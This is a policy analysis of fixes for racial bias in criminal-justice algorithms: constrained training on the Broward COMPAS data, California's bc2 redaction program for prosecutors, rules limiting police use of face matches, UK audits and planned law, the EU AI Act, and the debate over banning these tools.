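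Face recognition has little label bias, because whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on police judgment. Its data problem is that developers train on too few faces from some groups, which probably explains much of the gap in false matches. But police can set a stricter threshold for a match, and basic checks could have prevented the best-known wrongful arrests. The way police use the technology is therefore the main explanation for the harm, although poor training data made some people more likely to be harmed. Past arrests also matter, because they determine whose photographs are in a custody gallery.

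## Repairs, limits and bans

Responses to these tools range from adjusting the software to banning it. Researchers have tested most of the repairs on stored data, while most of the evidence on limits and bans comes from lawsuits, audits and journalism.

### Forcing a model to treat groups equally

A developer can equalize error rates after training by giving each race its own threshold. This approach raised estimated violent crime in the Broward simulation and would probably face constitutional objections. The alternative is constrained training, which penalizes a gap in error rates between groups as well as the mistakes that ordinary training minimizes.

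Suppose one model makes 200 mistakes and flags Black people at a rate 30 percentage points higher than everyone else. Another makes 230 mistakes but has a gap of 10 points. If each point of the gap counts as one extra mistake, the totals are 230 and 240, and training picks the first model. If each point counts as two, the totals are 260 and 250, and training picks the second. A developer can try many values for this penalty and choose among the resulting models.

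Cofone and Khern-am-nuai ran a search of this kind on the Broward data. The model that flagged Black people and others at nearly the same rate was less accurate than their most accurate model, by 31 percent for Black people and 4.5 percent for everyone else. They got similar results when they equalized error rates instead.

Besides their argument that arrests are a poor measure of crime, there is a simpler reason to be wary of these figures. The label in this part of the study appears to be the COMPAS score itself, so a model loses accuracy whenever it disagrees with COMPAS. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore used follow-up records to check the two models against actual rearrests:

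| | Most accurate model | Most equal model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly flagged | 63 | 2 |
| Black people rearrested but not flagged | 107 | 250 |
| Others wrongly flagged | 27 | 1 |
| Others rearrested but not flagged | 124 | 171 |

The article uses "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently, but it explains that low-risk people became extremely unlikely to get a high-risk label, which fits this reading. The constrained model seems to have achieved equality mainly by flagging hardly anyone. It wrongly flagged 87 fewer people but missed 190 more who were rearrested. A court might accept that trade-off if a flag meant months in jail, but a score that flags almost nobody is of little use to a court. Models between the two extremes would better show the trade-off involved in a moderate repair.

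Many different models can be about equally accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues, who say this is true of almost every prediction problem. A developer could therefore compare the racial gaps of several such models and sell the one with the smallest. This repair doesn't reduce accuracy on the recorded label, though some gap will usually remain if base rates differ.

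### Leaving out the records that police shape most

Another repair is to stop using the inputs that depend most on where police look. The PSA does this in part by counting past convictions, while the COMPAS pretrial scale counts arrests even if they led to no conviction. In New York, a regression inspired by the PSA had a somewhat smaller racial gap in release rates than a machine-learning algorithm did, though a larger one than the judges did.

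Dropping criminal history altogether would do more to reduce the racial difference in scores. It accounted for most of that difference on the federal probation tool, but it also supplied half the points, so removing it would probably make the score much worse at ranking people by risk.

Changing the outcome that a system predicts is often easier to justify. A developer can predict arrests for violent crimes instead of all arrests, and police can forecast only the crimes that victims report, but neither change removes unequal reporting.

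### Hiding race from prosecutors

A 2022 California law is meant to reduce racial bias in human charging decisions. Prosecutors must make their initial decision from a police report with race, skin color and people's names removed. They then review the full file and must explain any change.

Removing these details by hand would be slow, so the state encouraged prosecutors to use AI. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) developed a program for this, bc2, and tested it in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*. The program converts a report to text, uses a language model to find the officer's narrative, then uses the model again to replace revealing details with neutral labels. Which words to replace depends on context, because "Will" can be a name or a verb, and "black" can describe a suspect or a car. The program also removes some details that the law doesn't mention, such as hairstyles,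 addresses, neighborhoods and shop names.

Of California's 58 counties, 29 said they used bc2 and 17 used something else. Five said they were not complying with the law, and seven did not answer. Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

The researchers tested the program on 1,067 police reports from 88 jurisdictions around the country. After redaction, 3.3 percent of the narratives still contained something the law requires removing. This measure is strict, since a single missed name in a 10,000-word narrative counts as a failure. The failure rate was 6.7 percent when location details were included, down from 30 percent for the first version, which had often missed abbreviations such as "B/M" for a Black man. The true rate may be a little higher, because the researchers used the same reports to find the errors and to measure the improvement.

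A narrative can comply with the law and still reveal a person's race. To measure this, Walia and colleagues had a language model rate possible racial clues in 1,445 reports. For each kind of redaction, they left out the clues it would remove and used the remaining ratings to predict whether the arrested person was white. They calculated the AUC by comparing pairs of people arrested in the same county, one white and one not.

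| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.82 |
| After the redactions the law requires | 0.70 |
| After everything bc2 is designed to remove | 0.63 |
| Only the alleged offense and other basic facts | 0.53 |

By this measure, the required redactions remove about 40 percent of the racial information that the full narrative adds to the basic facts. The program's extra redactions raise that to about two-thirds. Walia and colleagues suggest that California add locations to its list. These results are based on software's guesses about race, though, and an experienced prosecutor may be better or worse at guessing.

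Better redaction is useful only if it changes who gets charged. The researchers have finished a randomized trial of this, but their study does not report the results. Earlier research on racial bias in charging is mixed, so there may be less bias to remove than the law's supporters expect. The researchers also suggest that in a county where most arrested people come from one disadvantaged group, prosecutors might assume that every anonymous suspect belongs to it and treat everyone more harshly. Hiding race at this stage also can't undo a biased decision about whom to arrest or what to write in the report.

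### When a face match is only a lead

The usual limit on face recognition lets officers treat a match as a lead but not as an identification. Detroit adopted this rule in 2019, but its police still arrested Porcha Woodruff in 2023, after a match and a line-up that included the matched photograph.

Robert Williams's June 2024 settlement with Detroit addresses that sequence. Police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They also may not put a person in a line-up without independent evidence linking that person to the crime. The city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to train officers, including on the technology's higher error rates for people of color, and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, so it has more force than an internal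 policy, but it applies only to Detroit.

Several states have similar but usually looser rules. Washington, Alabama and Maryland do not let police use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. A "sole basis" rule can fail because a tainted line-up can look like a second piece of evidence. Maryland's 2024 law addresses this by requiring the additional evidence to be independently obtained.

Virginia's 2022 law also sets a technical standard, requiring an algorithm to find at least 98 percent of true matches in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The 98 percent requirement does little to prevent wrongful arrests, because it limits missed matches, not false ones. In the British laboratory test, Cognitec's software reached 98 percent at a threshold where its false positives differed sharply by race. How well the law protects innocent people therefore depends on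 how strictly officials interpret "minimal variation."

Corroboration rules also depend on judges and defendants knowing that police used the software, since a judge who doesn't know about a match can't ask what supports it. After a 2024 killing in Cleveland, police obtained a face recognition search using software from the company Clearview AI. The ACLU of Ohio, a civil liberties group, argues in *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology* that police improperly hid their reliance on the search when they applied for a search warrant.

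A federal lawsuit in Kentucky may give such rules constitutional backing. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence arrested for check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges that under the department's own policy, a match could not establish a suspect's identity.

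On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

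This is an early ruling on whether to dismiss the case, so the judge assumed that the plaintiff's factual claims were true. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, no court has found him liable, and he may be able to raise immunity again once there is more evidence. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, but it matters because it treats the lack of corroboration as a possible constitutional violation, so an officer who ignores a department's policy could have to pay damages. ID Tech also reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

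### Britain's audits and planned law

Britain has no law specific to police face recognition, but forces must follow data protection law. The ICO (2025) announced its first audit of their compliance in August 2025, noting the risks of discrimination and misidentification. The audit covered South Wales Police and Gwent Police and found a "high level of assurance" in their procedures, according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*.

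The regulator's later audit of five forces was less reassuring. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the audit found inconsistent compliance and a need for significant improvements. Forces did better with live cameras than with searches of stored images. Areas needing urgent attention included staff training, records of where images came from, how long forces kept them, and checks for accuracy and bias. The regulator made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

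A data protection audit mainly examines procedures. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* reports that when auditors visited Essex Police in November 2025, the force had stopped using its live cameras because of early findings about racial differences. The auditors still rated its data protection compliance for live face recognition "reasonable", noting that the force had escalated and monitored the risk of bias. That is a fair judgment of how the force managed the problem, but it doesn't mean that the cameras treat everyone equally.

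On November 4, 2026, the government announced plans for its own law. The plans, set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), include independent testing for bias by age, sex and race, a legal code of practice for police, and a separate code for private businesses such as shops. Police would have to base their use of the technology on intelligence and keep it proportionate. In extreme cases, a new watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it.

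The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) says that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. The government "intends to introduce" this change, but Parliament has not yet passed it. A power to stop a force would be a real change, since British police chiefs were free to abandon a less biased threshold in 2024. Its usefulness will depend on whether forces keep search logs, thresholds and results, and whether the watchdog can see them.

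Meanwhile, police are expanding their use of face recognition. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of live camera vans, and the replacement algorithm for searches of stored images will be available to forces in 2027. On November 20, 2026, Big Brother Watch (2026) objected to a trial in which 100 Metropolitan Police officers are using handheld face recognition on London's streets, saying it lets them scan people without their consent. South Wales already has a documented racial disparity in whom officers choose to scan with handheld devices, and testing the algorithm for bias would not reveal it.

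### What the European Union forbids

The EU's AI Act combines bans with rules for permitted uses. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person from data about them. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

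Because of the word "solely", a score that combined profiling with facts about an alleged crime might be legal. A list that ranked people who were not suspected of anything, as Chicago's could, would be hard to defend under the Act. The ban concerns predictions about individuals, so it generally doesn't cover maps of where burglaries are likely.

The Act also prohibits police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. Each use normally needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority, although police can start without it in an emergency if they apply for it within 24 hours.

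Many of the other tools count as high-risk under the Act, including searches of stored images and risk scores that don't rely solely on profiling. Developers will have to examine their data for bias and design their systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. Until then, the Act does more to forbid certain uses than to regulate the quality of the tools police and courts may keep.

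### Places that stopped

Los Angeles ended two predictive policing programs. In 2019 it dropped Operation LASER, which included a list of supposed chronic offenders, after the police commission's inspector general found that nearly half the people on the list had at most one arrest for violent crime. In April 2020 it stopped using PredPol, which the police chief attributed to budget pressures from the pandemic. The inspector general had earlier been unable to determine whether PredPol reduced crime.

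In 2019, Chicago retired its list of people at risk of involvement in shootings. The city's inspector general later criticized the program's unreliable scores, poor training and weak controls on who could see the scores. Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, had already stopped using its software when the city council banned predictive policing in June 2020. The council can make an exception only if it finds the technology will not perpetuate bias.

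Police in Los Angeles and Chicago ended programs that nobody had shown to work. The public debate in both cities included concern about race, but cost and weak results made the programs easier to give up. None of these withdrawals came with a study of whether policing became more equal afterward.

In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban police face recognition, and Boston and others followed. Some governments later relaxed their bans. Virginia effectively banned local police from using the technology in 2021, then allowed it under conditions the next year. New Orleans banned it in 2020, but in July 2022, during a rise in violent crime, the city allowed police to use it to search for suspects in serious cases.

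Lifting the ban in New Orleans brought little visible benefit at first. *Politico* reviewed the first year of searches and found that police had completed 15, 14 of them for Black suspects. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Those numbers are too small to give a reliable error rate, but they do not support the hope that lifting the ban would quickly help solve many violent crimes.

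Opinion also shifted on risk scores. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organization that works to reduce pretrial detention, had promoted them for years as a fairer alternative to cash bail. In February 2020 it announced that the scores could no longer be part of its solution, because they relied on data shaped by racial inequality. Its decision did not rest on a new trial showing that the scores had made courts more unequal. That November, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with a system based on risk scores, so cash bail remained. Some opponents of the law disliked the scores, and others wanted to keep cash bail.

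### The argument over bans

Opponents of bans point out that someone still has to make the decisions a banned tool informed. New York's judges had no risk score and still discriminated against Black defendants when deciding whom to release. The best evidence against banning risk scores comes from Utah's randomized trial, where judges who saw the PSA released more defendants without cash bail. A ban there would probably mean more cash bail, though the published results don't show how the effect differed by race.

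The same reasoning applies to predictive policing and face recognition. In the Los Angeles trial, the racial makeup of arrests was about the same whether the patrol map came from PredPol or an analyst, so banning the software alone might change little. Detectives without face recognition rely more on witnesses, whose mistakes contributed to well over half of the convictions that DNA evidence has overturned in the United States. Police would also lose leads. The Home Office credits fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, with 173 arrests in six months. It also reports that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the previous year, but there is no comparison area to show how much of the fall was due to the cameras.

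This argument is only as good as the tool. Chicago's list had not reduced violence, so there was little for a ban to sacrifice.

Supporters of bans reply that the safeguards proposed instead don't work in practice. Their best evidence is the *Washington Post* investigation, which found that most of the police departments it examined had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence. British inspectors found similar lapses. In Reno, Nevada, the police had no policy on face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. An officer who arrested a man after a casino's system matched his face testified that the department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification. He has since had training and said he would not make the same decision again.

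Yu and Wessler make the American Civil Liberties Union's case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. They count 14 wrongful arrests, the latest that of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. Police arrested her on a warrant from Maryland, a state she had never visited. Such cases show that checks fail, but officers might have avoided most of the known arrests by following rules like Detroit's.

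In 2022 New Orleans passed an ordinance that permitted limited use of face recognition in place of a ban. Police could search for particular suspects but had to report their searches to the city council. In 2025 the *Washington Post* revealed that officers had spent two years receiving automatic alerts from a private network of live face recognition cameras, which the ordinance did not appear to allow. Police left most of the resulting arrests out of their reports to the council.

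Bans have the same problem, though less so in the known cases. The *Post* reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had asked neighboring agencies to run face searches that their own cities prohibited. Once someone finds a search, a ban is simpler to enforce than a corroboration rule, because the search itself is the violation and no one has to investigate what else the detective knew. But someone has to find the search first, and a department that can hide its searches from a judge can also hide them when they are banned.
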